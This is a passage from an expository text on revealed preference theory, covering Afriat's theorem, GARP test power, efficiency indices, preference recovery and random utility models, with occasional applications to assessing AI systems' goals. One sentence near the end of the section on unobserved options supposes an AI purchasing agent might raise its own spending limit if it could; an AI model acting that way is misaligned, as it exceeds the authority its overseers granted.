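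*Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes two fast, practical ways to run the test. A researcher can list which baskets are directly revealed preferred to which, use a standard algorithm to add the preferences implied by chains of these comparisons, and check whether any basket is strictly and directly revealed preferred to one ranked above it. Or she can give Afriat's inequalities to a linear programming solver, which also returns an estimate of the utility levels.

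### What straight budget lines cannot test

Surprisingly, the first of Afriat's statements implies the last. If any utility function fits the purchases, and the shopper always likes some nearby basket better, then a continuous and concave one fits too. Crawford and De Rock state that concavity has no testable implications in this setting, although economists often justify it on psychological grounds, saying that extra units of a good matter less and less or that people like variety.

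For example, suppose a man's utility for $a$ kilos of rice and $b$ kilos of lentils is $a^2 + b^2$. He dislikes mixtures, and would rather have nine kilos of either than five kilos of each. When the prices differ, he spends all his money on the cheaper good. So does a second man, whose utility is $a + b$ and who cares only about total weight. When the prices are equal, the first man buys only one good, and the second may do the same because he doesn't mind which he buys. Any purchases the first man makes therefore also fit the second man's utility function, even though the second function is concave and the first is not. Their choices would differ if someone offered them either nine kilos of rice or five kilos each of rice and lentils, because the first man would take the rice and the second would take the mixture.

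So the conclusion depends on prices that stay the same however much the shopper buys. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) studies choices when prices vary with quantity, which makes budgets nonlinear. It gives a test for convex preferences, meaning that a mixture of two baskets is never worse than the worse of the two. With nonlinear budgets, this test is in general stricter than the test for maximizing some increasing preference. But if the *unaffordable* baskets form a convex set, as they do when shops give bulk discounts, GARP is again enough, even with infinitely many observations.

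By contrast, choices from straight budget lines can refute smoothness. Suppose our shopper buys $(3,3)$ in both weeks, which costs exactly 9 each time and satisfies GARP. At the first week's prices, she could have traded two kilos of rice for one of lentils, and at the second week's prices, one kilo of rice for two of lentils. A smooth utility function has only one rate of exchange at $(3,3)$, so it can't match both, and any utility function that fits these choices must have a kink there.

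### How often random choices pass

Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, point out that passing the test may be a triumph for economic theory, or the conditions may be so weak that "almost anything goes". We can easily check which is the case for the two weeks of rice and lentils.

In the first week the shopper can choose any point on a line from nine kilos of rice to four and a half kilos of lentils. In the second week the line runs from four and a half kilos of rice to nine kilos of lentils. The lines cross at $(3,3)$. She violates GARP only if each week's basket would have cost less in the other week than the basket she bought then. This requires the first basket to contain less than three kilos of rice and the second to contain less than three kilos of lentils. Each condition holds on one third of that week's line. If she picks a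 point on each line at random, the chance that both hold is $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac19$, so a shopper with no preferences passes 8 times in 9.

Bronars proposed this calculation in 1987 as a measure of a test's power, meaning the probability that the test rejects choices drawn uniformly at random from the budget lines. Here it is 1/9. Selten's *area*, from 1991, is the share of all possible behavior that the theory allows, here 8/9. With uniform random choice, Bronars's power is one minus Selten's area. Selten also suggested scoring a theory by its pass rate minus its area. If every shopper in a sample passed this test, the theory would score only $1 - \tfrac89 = \tfrac19$.

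Choosing better prices helps a little. Using prices of 1 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 2 raises the test's power, its chance of catching a shopper who chooses at random, to about 23%. With any two straight budget lines over two goods, power stays below 25%. But with the closer prices, a shopper who fails the test could have saved at most about 9% of her spending in either week, and many people would call that carelessness rather than evidence against having a goal. Adding observations helps much more, because the choice from each new budget can conflict with any earlier choice.

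Nobody shops the way the uniform benchmark assumes. In the example, the shopper fails only if she spends more than two thirds of her money on the more expensive good in both weeks. A shopper who chose on a whim but always spent between 40% and 60% of her money on each good would pass every time, so the test has no power against her. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, mention two attempts to improve on this benchmark, both by Andreoni and colleagues in 2013. One draws the random choices from those that real people made. The other measures how far the researcher would have to enlarge the budgets before consistent choices produced a violation. For the baskets $(5,2)$ and $(2,5)$, the budgets would have to grow by a third, which indicates a weak test.

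Gauthier and colleagues assess the test without assuming a particular kind of irrational shopper. They suppose that purchases change smoothly with prices, at no more than a known rate, and that the researcher observes purchases at randomly drawn prices. With enough observations, any smooth rule that matches the data must be close to the shopper's real one everywhere. If her real rule is far from any utility maximizer's, no utility maximizer's rule can match the data, and she will almost certainly fail the test. A researcher can therefore calculate how many observations are enough to detect a departure of a given size with a given probability. Passing then means that she is probably within that distance of maximizing some utility function, which is about as much as a finite record could show. They call these existence results because researchers seldom know how smooth demand is in practice.

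### How bad is a failure?

Most people who face more than a few budgets violate GARP somewhere, so economists usually also report how severe the violations are. The standard measure, again due to Afriat, is the *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI. To compute it, economists count basket $x^s$ as affordable in week $t$ only if it would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent that week. The index is the largest $e$, up to 1, at which no violation remains. For $(1,4)$ and $(4,1)$, each basket would have cost 6 when she spent 9 on the other, so the index is 2/3. Purchases that satisfy GARP have an index of 1.

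Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to the way researchers often describe a shopper with an index of 0.8, as wasting 20% of her income. She wasted money only if she could have gotten the same thing for less, and nobody has said what that thing is. It can't be utility in the ordinary sense, because no utility function fits her choices. It might be the baskets themselves. Our shopper could have bought both of hers for 12 instead of 18 by swapping the weeks, which saves a third and matches her index of 2/3. But the two figures match only because the example is symmetric. In an example Echenique constructs, a shopper spends 1 in each of two periods, and one basket would have cost 0.5 in the other period and the other 0.8. Her index is 0.8, which suggests she wasted 20%, but swapping would have saved 0.7 out of 2, or 35%.

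He does accept a narrower reading, which Polisson and Quah defend in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024). An index of 0.8 means that, for some utility function, she could not have gotten more utility on any purchase while spending 20% less, and that no utility function makes this true with a smaller percentage. The index measures how closely *some* goal can fit her choices, and it doesn't imply that she had that goal and pursued it wastefully.

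Echenique also objects to ranking people by the index. He imagines two shoppers who each switch between the same two sets of preferences. Alice acts on one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both have an index of 0.8, although Alice's behavior is much closer to having one stable goal. The index depends on how costly the inconsistencies are and may not reflect how often they occur. A rival measure, by Houtman and Maks, is the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with each other, which is 90% for Alice and 50% for Bob. This measure is better for judging whether an agent has a goal most of the time, though it counts a tiny violation the same as an enormous one.

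### Tests on people

*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) shows how much the allowance for power can matter. Ellis and Freeman ran three experiments in which each decision had several parts and a person's payment depended only on the total. In one, people divided money between risky investments; in another, they divided money between people; in the third, they shopped for fictitious goods, and the experimenters gave them the payoff formula. Someone who considers the whole decision, which Ellis and Freeman call broad bracketing, should behave as if maximizing a utility function of the total. Someone who brackets narrowly maximizes the same kind of function in each part as if the other parts didn't exist.

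Between 85% and 100% of participants, depending on the experiment, failed the test for broad bracketing, even with some allowance for small errors. Between 40% and 43% passed the test for narrow bracketing. Ellis and Freeman also tested a mixture of the two, in which people partly take the other parts into account. More people passed this test than either of the others, so the mixture would have looked like the best theory on pass rates alone. But it also allows more kinds of behavior, so more people would pass by luck. When Ellis and Freeman adjusted for this with Selten's score, they classified 73% of people as narrow bracketers, 14% as broad bracketers and 5% as the mixture.

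These experiments also show that a test can reject a stable goal because the researcher defined it over the wrong outcomes. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of \$240 and a 25% chance of \$1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of \$750 and a 75% chance of losing \$1,000. Most people, 73%, took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning \$240 and a 75% chance of losing \$760. The two rejected options would have given a 25% chance of winning \$250 and a 75% chance of losing \$750, which is \$10 better in either case. An observer who recorded only the totals would conclude that these people can't be maximizing anything sensible, though one who recorded each choice separately might find them perfectly consistent.

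People who are consistent in one setting needn't be consistent in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, matched supermarket records for 1,055 Chinese shoppers with 22 decisions each had made about risky investments. To have enough statistical power, they used only customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. The two sets of consistency scores were uncorrelated, whether measured by the CCEI or by any of three rival indices. In a further experiment with 302 other customers, scores on tasks about risk, sharing and food were moderately correlated. Supermarket purchases were also more random than experimental choices and depended on such things as the season and discounts. So consistency doesn't seem to be a single trait, and we probably shouldn't infer much about how coherent someone is in general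 from one good score.

### When there are many goods

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, show that the test becomes much easier to pass as the number of goods grows, and real shoppers buy hundreds of goods. In their illustration with two budgets and two goods, 40/49 of all possible behavior, or about 82%, satisfies GARP. Adding a third good raises this to about 95%.

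The rice and lentils show why. Suppose there are $K$ goods instead of two. Half of them cost 1 in the first week and 2 in the second, and the other half cost 2 and then 1. A shopper who spreads her 9 evenly over all the goods buys a basket that would have cost 11.25 in the other week, because half of her spending would have doubled and the other half would only have halved. To violate GARP she must, in both weeks, put more than two thirds of her money into the half of the goods that is expensive at the time. With two goods, a random division of her money does this a third of the time in each week. With twenty goods it happens only about 6% of the time, for the same reason that twenty coin tosses rarely give two thirds heads. The share of random behavior that passes rises quickly:

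| Number of goods | Random behavior that passes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88.9% |
| 4 | 93.3% |
| 10 | 97.9% |
| 20 | 99.6% |

Crawford and Tian prove a general version. Let $A_K$ be Selten's area with $K$ goods and $T$ observations. Then

$$A_K \ge 1 - C_T\, e^{-cK},$$

where $C_T$ is the number of possible cycles among $T$ observations and $c$ is a positive constant. As the number of goods grows, the share of behavior that passes therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast. The theorem has three assumptions. The number of observations stays fixed. The ratio of a good's price in one period to its price in another stays within fixed bounds. And price differences across goods don't fade away as goods are added: around every possible cycle, at least one step has an average price ratio that stays above 1 by some fixed margin. A cycle has to go through such a step, and it can do so only if spending is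 lopsided in the right direction.

An exponential rate could still be too slow to matter in practice, so Crawford and Tian ran simulations with price variation like that in grocery scanner data from 2,100 households in Denver. With 10 observations, more than 90% of behavior passes once there are 9 goods, and more than 95% once there are 11. With 50 observations, it still takes only 20 goods to reach 95%. Reducing price variation has a larger effect than adding observations. With 25 observations, halving the spread of prices raises the number of goods needed to reach 90% from 14 to 42.

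They also tried two remedies. One is to assume that preferences are separable, meaning that the goods fall into groups and what the shopper buys in one group doesn't affect how she ranks baskets in another. With 24 goods and 10 observations, 99.96% of behavior passes the ordinary test. At most 73% passes if the researcher assumes three groups of eight, and at most 7% with six groups of four. This makes the test much more demanding, but a shopper who fails may still have a stable utility function that isn't separable in this way. The other remedy is to choose the budgets carefully. One design from the experimental literature, with 25 budgets and 20 goods, lets only 60% of behavior pass, compared with 99% under the simulated grocery prices. Another design adjusts each budget so that the previous basket is just affordable. Surprisingly, this turned out to be less demanding when there were many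 goods, because one extreme price can push the next budget so far that it hardly crosses the others.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants to test whether an AI system has coherent goals by watching it divide a resource among many uses. Suppose a system splits its computing time among 24 projects on ten occasions, and the projects' relative costs vary about as much as grocery prices. Satisfying GARP would be almost no evidence that the system has a goal, because a system that divided its time at random would pass 9,996 times in 10,000.

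Agents with complicated options can still be tested, and the theorem does not show that they are more coherent. It gives equal weight to all possible divisions of the budget, and when there are many goods, nearly all of these spread the money thinly. Erratic behavior is easier to detect when spending is more concentrated. In the example with $K$ goods, a shopper who spends her whole budget on one randomly chosen good violates GARP a quarter of the time, whether there are two goods or two thousand. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of observations and straight budget lines. In the drinks example, which used choices from menus, going from three options to four had the opposite effect and made the test far harder to pass, but the number of menus also grew from 4 to 11, and they overlapped heavily. A researcher who can choose which options to offer, and can offer the same ones again in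 different combinations, can still design a test that random behavior would almost certainly fail.

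## How closely do consistent choices pin down the utility function?

If one utility function fits a shopper's purchases, infinitely many do. When $U$ fits, so do $2U$, $U^3$ and every other function that ranks the baskets in the same order, because the best basket she can afford stays the best. Economists call a utility function *ordinal* when only this order has meaning. The change in numbers doesn't matter if we only want to know which basket she will choose. But functions that fit the same purchases can also rank the baskets differently, and then they make different predictions.

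### One record, opposite rankings

Take the shopper who spent 9 a week and satisfied GARP by buying five kilos of rice and two of lentils in one week, and two of rice and five of lentils in the next. If we set both $\lambda$s to 1, Afriat's inequalities become $u^2 \le u^1 + 3$ and $u^1 \le u^2 + 3$, so either basket can be better by as much as 3. Utility levels of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both acceptable, and Afriat's formula turns them into

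$$U_A(a,b) = \min\{a+2b-8,\ 2a+b-9\}, \qquad U_B(a,b) = \min\{a+2b-9,\ 2a+b-8\}.$$

Under $U_A$, the basket $(5,2)$ is worth 1 and $(2,5)$ is worth 0; under $U_B$, the values are reversed. Both functions rationalize both purchases, and no relabeling turns one into the other. If she could choose freely between the two baskets, $U_A$ predicts she would take the rice-heavy one and $U_B$ the lentil-heavy one. We can't tell from her purchases which prediction is right, because whenever she bought one basket, she couldn't afford the other.

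### What the record does imply

Her purchases do settle how some baskets compare. A basket of three kilos of rice and two of lentils would have cost less than 9 in both weeks, so every increasing utility function that fits the record ranks it below both of her purchases. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a formula for utility. The basic idea is to add a hypothetical purchase to the record and check whether the longer record still satisfies GARP.

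Suppose that in a third week both goods cost 1 a kilo and she has 7 to spend. Both of her earlier baskets would cost exactly 7, so whatever she buys is revealed at least as good as either. If she bought more than five kilos of rice, her new basket would have cost less than 9 in the first week, when she chose $(5,2)$ over it, and she would violate GARP. If she bought less than two kilos, the same problem would arise with the second week. So if her tastes are stable, she will buy between two and five kilos of rice, with any amount in that range possible, and spend the rest on lentils. $U_A$ predicts four kilos of rice and $U_B$ predicts three.

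We can also put bounds on her tradeoffs. How many kilos of lentils, together with three kilos of rice, would be exactly as good for her as $(5,2)$? It takes at least three, because she could have bought $(3,3)$ in the first week and didn't. The first two weeks give no upper limit. For example, the function

$$U_C(a,b) = \min\{a+2b-8,\ 8a+4b-46,\ 5a+b-25\}$$

fits both purchases but ranks $(5,2)$ above three kilos of rice and *ten* of lentils. Now suppose she buys $(3,4)$ in the third week. Since $(5,2)$ cost the same, $(3,4)$ must be at least as good, and the answer lies between three and four kilos. One more purchase has turned an unlimited range into a narrow one. It still doesn't tell us how she ranks $(5,2)$ against $(2,5)$, because $(3,4)$ is at least as good as both.

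Assumptions that no purchase could refute can affect these bounds. Suppose we have data from only the first two weeks and want to know how the shopper ranks four kilos of each good against her two purchases. This basket contains more than a half-and-half mixture of those purchases. Every concave utility function makes the mixture at least as good as the worse purchase, so $(4,4)$ must be better than at least one of them. But a shopper who dislikes mixtures could have made the same purchases and rank $(4,4)$ below both. As we saw, purchases on straight budget lines can't refute concavity, so an economist who assumes it for convenience gets a conclusion that the data alone don't support. Here the third purchase makes the assumption unnecessary, since $(4,4)$ contains more than $(3,4)$.

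### What more purchases buy

Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, asked whether a finite number of purchases can reveal how a person ranks two baskets she has never chosen between. They assume that her preferences are smooth and that she faces a sequence of prices that leads her to buy baskets arbitrarily close to every basket of interest. Then, unless she is indifferent between the two baskets, some finite number of purchases will reveal which she prefers. But no number fixed in advance is enough for every pair. Predicting her demand is easier, because for any accuracy we choose, some finite number of purchases is enough to predict what she will buy at all prices in a closed and bounded range.

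Mas-Colell proved the classic convergence result in *On revealed preference analysis* (1978). Suppose a researcher records a shopper's purchases at more and more prices, and after each one picks a preference that fits the record so far. Under certain conditions, these guesses converge to the only preference that explains the shopper's entire demand function, no matter which fitting preferences the researcher picks. The observed prices must eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible price. The shopper's demand must also satisfy a condition at extreme prices and an "income-Lipschitz" condition, which limits how fast her purchases can change as her income changes.

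Without such conditions, even the entire demand function may not be enough to identify a person's preferences. The economist Lloyd Shapley constructed two different preferences that lead to the same purchases at every price. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018) explain in *Preference Identification* that the two share the same rates of exchange between goods at the baskets people buy. More purchase data would therefore not distinguish them, but we could tell them apart by asking people to choose between pairs of baskets.

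### Fitting every choice and still being wrong

Even an endless series of choices between pairs can fail to rule out a badly wrong utility function. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) illustrates this with an example that we can think of as a boy who always prefers a larger slice of cake. An experimenter offers him pairs of slices of every size, but never offers him no cake. Consider a utility function that is 1 for no cake, falls steadily to 0 at a slice of $1/k$ of the cake, and then rises steadily to 1 for the whole cake. If the smallest slice so far was a hundredth of the cake, this function fits all his choices with $k = 100$. Offering a thousandth rules out that function, but $k = 1000$ then fits just as well. However long the experimenter continues, her estimates may never rule out that the boy likes no cake as much as the whole cake.

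She would not have this trouble if she could see all infinitely many answers. If his preferences are continuous, so that tiny changes in a slice don't reverse a clear preference, then having no cake can't be better for him than the tiny slices he always turns down. But any finite set of answers leaves room for a dip too narrow for her to have noticed. The general situation is even worse. Chambers and colleagues prove that, whatever a person's true preference, there are continuous preferences that fit each finite experiment perfectly yet converge to complete indifference. This can happen even if the experimenter knows which choices reflect a strict preference and every estimate respects them.

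To avoid this, the experimenter has to restrict the class of preferences she considers. The convergence theorem in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* requires every preference in the class to be *locally strict*, meaning that whenever $x$ is at least as good as $y$, there are options $x'$ and $y'$, arbitrarily close to $x$ and $y$, with $x'$ strictly better than $y'$. The class must also be closed, meaning that if preferences in the class converge, their limit is in the class too. The cake functions are locally strict but their limit isn't, because in the limit the boy is indifferent between no cake and everything else. The experimenter can exclude all the cake functions by assuming that he prefers more cake to less. The experiment must also use options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and must eventually compare every two options it uses.

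If some preference in such a class always fits, then every way of choosing a fitting preference leads to the same limit. This is surprising because the experimenter sees only one choice from each pair and can never directly distinguish a preference from indifference. She also doesn't have to assume that the person has a stable preference. For the standard case in which people prefer more to less, Chambers and colleagues show that either the person's choices eventually rule out every such preference, or the set of preferences that fit shrinks toward a single one. The assumption that people prefer more to less, which gives GARP something to test, therefore also makes it possible to learn what the person wants.

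### Why gambles reveal more

None of this gives the numbers in a utility function any meaning beyond their order. Choices among gambles can, as the example of the café's mystery cup suggested. Suppose the customer can have either coffee or a gamble that yields tea with probability $p$ and juice otherwise. If she maximizes average utility, she is indifferent at $p = 2/3$ when her utilities for tea, coffee and juice are 3, 2 and 0, and at $p = 1/5$ when they are 10, 2 and 0. Her choices from a few such offers would therefore refute at least one of the two functions.

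The argument extends to any two utility functions that predict the same choices among gambles. Rescale both so that tea is worth 1 and juice 0. Each must then give coffee a utility equal to the probability at which she is indifferent, and since there is only one such probability, the two functions agree. The same reasoning works for any other drink she ranks between tea and juice, and a similar gamble takes care of drinks outside that range. If $u$ and $v$ both explain her choices, then

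$$v(x) = \alpha\, u(x) + \beta, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Economists call such a utility function *cardinal*. Only its scale and origin are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Utilities of 13, 12 and 10 predict the same choices between gambles as 3, 2 and 0. The squares, 9, 4 and 0, put the drinks in the same order but predict different choices, such as taking an even chance of tea or juice over a coffee.

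This relies on more than consistency. She has to rank gambles by their average utility, believe the probabilities, and use them as given. If she treats a 90% chance of tea as if it were 80%, the observer will get the utility of coffee wrong. If the weather decides the gamble, tea must also be worth as much to her on a hot day as on a cold one. Even when all this holds, a high number for coffee may mean she likes coffee almost as much as tea, or only that she dislikes taking chances. The numbers also don't let us compare two customers, because doubling all of one customer's utilities changes none of her choices.

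Because the scale and origin of utility are arbitrary, a sequence of correct estimates can also converge to a wrong one. Suppose that after the $k$th choice an analyst reports a utility of $1 + 3/k$ for tea, $1 + 2/k$ for coffee and 1 for juice. Each report is correct, since it predicts the same choices between gambles as 3, 2 and 0. But as $k$ grows, all three utilities approach 1, and in the limit the customer appears indifferent among the drinks. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) uses a similar example to show that estimated preferences can converge to the truth while the utilities that represent them do not, even when the analyst keeps the overall size of the utilities constant.

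Fixing the utilities of two prizes solves the problem. In their main theorem the prizes are sums of money, and the smallest possible sum has a utility of 0 and the largest a utility of 1. If a person finds a sum in between as attractive as a gamble that pays the largest sum with probability p and the smallest otherwise, that sum has a utility of p. Similar preferences give similar probabilities, so the utilities converge whenever the preferences do. Money helps because the analyst can assume from the start that people prefer more of it, but can't make any such assumption about drinks.

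### How much data is enough?

Convergence doesn't establish how many observations are enough. By a stricter standard from computer science, a class of rules is *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if some fixed number of random examples is enough to find a rule that is nearly right with high probability, whichever rule in the class is true. Kübler and colleagues report that Beigman and Vohra applied this standard to demand in 2006 and found that the set of all demand functions from monotone, convex preferences is too rich to be PAC-learnable. Demand becomes learnable under a Lipschitz condition like Mas-Colell's.

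The usual measure of how rich a class is, its *VC dimension*, also connects learning with testing. It is the largest number of questions for which *every* pattern of answers fits something in the class. In the earlier gambles between tea and juice, with coffee ranked somewhere in between, either answer to a single question fits some utility for coffee. But no utility fits a customer who takes the gamble at a 30% chance of tea and refuses it at 60%, so the VC dimension for questions of this type is 1. Ten different questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and only 11 of them fit. Because so few patterns fit, the theory is easy to refute and the utility is quick to learn. An observer who halves the remaining range with each question will know the utility of coffee to within about a thousandth after ten answers, if the customer makes no mistakes.

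If a theory's VC dimension is finite, any list with more questions than that number has some combination of answers that would refute the theory. If it is infinite, there are arbitrarily long lists on which no answers could refute the theory, though answers to other lists might. For example, the class of all rankings of an endless supply of chatbot replies has infinite VC dimension. Comparisons that never reuse a reply can't refute the theory that someone chooses by such a ranking, but if we rule out ties, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A does refute it.

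Basu and Echenique calculated the VC dimension for several theories of choice under uncertainty. Chambers and colleagues report that it is finite for expected utility and for Choquet expected utility, a generalization in which the weights people give to events needn't add up as probabilities do. It is also finite for max-min expected utility when there are only two possible states of the world. (A max-min chooser considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the one that makes it look worst.)

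Even with a finite VC dimension, the observer may still need an enormous sample. *Recovering Utility* also bounds the error when people sometimes choose against their preferences. If the VC dimension is finite and doubling both baskets never changes which one a person prefers, the bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(4d)}$, where $d$ is the number of goods and $n$ is the number of random pairs. Halving the bound takes 256 times as many choices with two goods, and 4,096 times as many with three. This is a worst-case guarantee, and actual estimates may improve much faster, but it suggests how quickly the amount of data needed can grow when the observer assumes little about the form of the utility function.

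### Reporting a set of utility functions

A finite record of choices usually fits many utility functions, so the estimate may have to be a set of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) takes this approach to an enemy radar that adjusts its settings to whatever it is tracking. The observer flies a drone in various ways and records how the radar responds. The drone's maneuvers, the vector $\alpha_k$, correspond to prices, and the radar's response $\beta_k$ corresponds to a basket of goods. The radar can choose any response that satisfies $\alpha_k \cdot \beta \le 1$, just as a shopper can buy anything within her budget.

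The observer then checks whether Afriat's inequalities have a solution. With $N$ maneuvers, this is a linear program with $2N$ unknowns and about $N^2$ inequalities. If there is no solution, the radar isn't maximizing any increasing utility function under this constraint. Each solution gives a utility function through Afriat's formula. The observer keeps the whole family of these functions and uses it to predict a range of future responses. She also chooses her own maneuvers, whereas the usual IRL methods rely on whatever behavior they are given.

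Utility functions that fit the same choices can rank two options in opposite orders, as $U_A$ and $U_B$ do. This is a stronger reason for keeping the whole family of functions than the one Krishnamurthy gives. He argues that a single best estimate "is not useful" because any increasing transformation of a utility function fits equally well. An observer could remove that ambiguity by convention, and it never affects which response she predicts.

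The family also omits some utility functions that fit the data. In the rice and lentils example, every function that Afriat's formula produces from the first two weeks ranks three kilos of rice and six of lentils at least as high as $(5,2)$. But $U_C$ fits the same two weeks and ranks $(5,2)$ above three kilos of rice and ten of lentils. An observer who took the formula's functions for the full set would be too confident about this tradeoff, though she would still forecast the right range at equal prices, two to five kilos of rice. Adding the hypothetical choice to the record first, as in Varian's approach, gives the right answer in both cases.

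### Options that were never on offer

All the convergence results assume that the data eventually come close to every option the observer cares about. Chambers and colleagues point out that if an experimenter leaves out a whole region of options, the person's preferences there are very hard to gauge, and that answers from elsewhere don't help unless the experimenter assumes something about how the regions are connected.

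A strong theory can connect observed choices to unobserved ones. If the café's customer maximizes expected utility, the observer needs only her choices among gambles from a small region, say those that give tea, coffee and juice each a probability between 30% and 40%. From these, the observer can work out her utilities for the three drinks, up to scale and origin, and predict whether she would choose tea for sure over any gamble on the same drinks. But the observer can't infer her utility for hot chocolate, because it doesn't affect any of the recorded choices. She could rank it above tea or below juice and still have made the same choices. The observer could assume that utility depends only on sweetness and caffeine, and estimate the value of hot chocolate from those. The prediction would then be only as good as that assumption, which choices among tea, coffee and juice may never test.

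An AI agent that buys office supplies with a card limited to $500 may satisfy GARP, and its purchases may give a narrow range of forecasts for next month's order. But they don't show what it would buy with $5 million, or whether it would raise its own limit if it could.

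## What do noisy choices and human comparisons add?

Suppose the woman in the café can have tea or coffee every morning for a year, and she takes tea on 73% of mornings. A test for a stable utility function can only classify her as inconsistent or indifferent, and neither classification captures the 73%. How often people choose each option can refute theories that a single choice can't, and it also seems to show how strongly they prefer one option to another.

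### Random utility

In a *random utility* model, every choice maximizes some utility function, but the function varies from one choice to the next. One person's mood may change, or the choices may come from people with different tastes. If we leave out ties, only the order of the options matters, so the model amounts to a list of rankings with a probability for each. The probability $\rho(x,A)$ that someone chooses $x$ from menu $A$ is then the total probability of the rankings that put $x$ above everything else in $A$.

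In a random utility model, adding options to a menu can never make people more likely to choose one that was already there, because any ranking that puts steak first among five dishes also puts it first among any two that include it. If 30% of diners order steak when the only alternative is fish, and 50% do when the menu also includes snails, no random utility model fits their choices.

With three drinks, we can say exactly what the difference between two menus means. The chance of taking tea over coffee counts every ranking with tea above coffee. The chance of taking tea from all three drinks counts only those with tea above juice as well. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the probability of one ranking: juice, then tea, then coffee. In general, the probability that $x$ is the best option in $A$ and worse than every option outside it is

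$$K(x,A) = \sum_{B \supseteq A} (-1)^{|B|-|A|}\, \rho(x,B),$$

where the sum runs over every menu $B$ that contains all of $A$. Economists call these sums Block-Marschak polynomials, after the two who introduced them around 1960. None of them can be negative if a random utility model is true. According to *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020), Falmagne proved that this condition is also sufficient: if no sum is negative, some distribution over rankings produces all the frequencies.

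An observer who has only pairwise comparisons can still test whether choices fit random utility. Anyone with a consistent ranking who prefers A to C must prefer A to B, B to C, or both, so the share who prefer A to C can't exceed the sum of the other two shares. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that for three options these "triangle inequalities" are all that random utility requires of pairwise choices. They rule out a population in which 90% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 90% prefer C to A. But they allow the same cycle with two thirds in place of 90%, which would occur if a third of the people ranked the options ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. No single ranking describes the majority's choices in that population, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

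### The same frequencies from different tastes

With three options, the frequencies determine the probability of every ranking, by subtractions like the one for tea, but with four they may not. In the usual example, from Fishburn, half of a population ranks the options $abcd$ (with $a$ first and $d$ last) and the other half ranks them $badc$. From any menu with both $a$ and $b$ on it, half the people take $a$ and half take $b$. If the menu has only one of those two, everyone takes it. From $c$ and $d$ alone, half take each. All of this is also true of a population in which half rank the options $abdc$ and half $bacd$. The two populations therefore have the same choice frequencies on every menu, though they have no ranking in common.

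In the first population, people who prefer $a$ to $b$ also prefer $c$ to $d$, while in the second they prefer $d$ to $c$. The frequencies show how many people hold each preference, but not which preferences the same person holds. An observer could tell the populations apart by watching one person choose from both menus, if that person's tastes don't change in between.

Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, show how much this can matter with an example in which voters rank four transport policies: rail ($a$), buses ($b$), a congestion charge ($c$) and bike lanes ($d$). A quarter of the voters rank them $abcd$, a quarter $badc$, an eighth $bacd$, and three eighths, the suburban commuters, $abdc$. A planner who knew the vote shares on every possible menu could conclude only that suburban commuters make up between 1/4 and 5/8 of the population. They also prove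 that ambiguity in random utility always has this source. Whenever two distributions over rankings give the same choice frequencies, a finite series of exchanges turns one into the other. In each exchange, two rankings with the same options in their top group swap their orderings of the remaining options.

The observer can avoid the ambiguity by assuming that some rankings never occur. But Chambers and Turansick (2024) show that as the number of options grows, the fraction of rankings that a model can allow while remaining identified rapidly approaches zero, so the observer would have to rule out almost all of them.

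Gambles offer a better solution. Suppose every café customer likes tea best and juice least, and set the utilities of those two drinks to 1 and 0. A customer will choose coffee over a gamble that gives tea with probability $p$ and juice otherwise if their utility for coffee is above $p$. By varying $p$ and recording the share who choose coffee, the observer learns the whole distribution of that utility. With more drinks, suitable gambles reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities. By a standard theorem in probability, these distributions determine the joint distribution, including which tastes tend to occur together. Lin (2026) uses this argument in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* to prove a 2006 theorem of Gul and Pesendorfer. The theorem assumes that everyone maximizes expected utility. Lin shows that the conclusion still holds if people may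 also give extra weight to disappointing outcomes. It fails under another modest generalization, in which each prize has a weight as well as a utility, when there are four or more prizes.

### Softmax choice and similar options

Most applied work uses the much narrower softmax model, in which the chance of choosing $x$ from a menu is proportional to $e^{u(x)}$ if we measure utility in units of noise.

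Rawat and Rust derive the softmax formula from random utility. They add an independent draw from an extreme value distribution to each option's utility, and softmax then gives the probability that an option has the highest total. This distribution looks like a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. For two options, the formula reduces to the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which $x$ beats $y$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y))})$.

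Under softmax, the ratio of the chances of taking $x$ and $y$ is $e^{u(x)-u(y)}$, whatever else is on the menu. This property, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, makes softmax easy to refute. In the standard counterexample, which Turansick (2021) credits to Debreu, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. We would expect half the commuters to keep driving, but under softmax the car and the red bus must stay equally popular, so a third of the commuters must now use each vehicle. This happens because softmax assumes independent errors, whereas anything that makes a commuter favor the red bus on a given morning also makes them favor the blue one. The same problem will arise when annotators pick the best of several chatbot answers and two of the answers are near copies.

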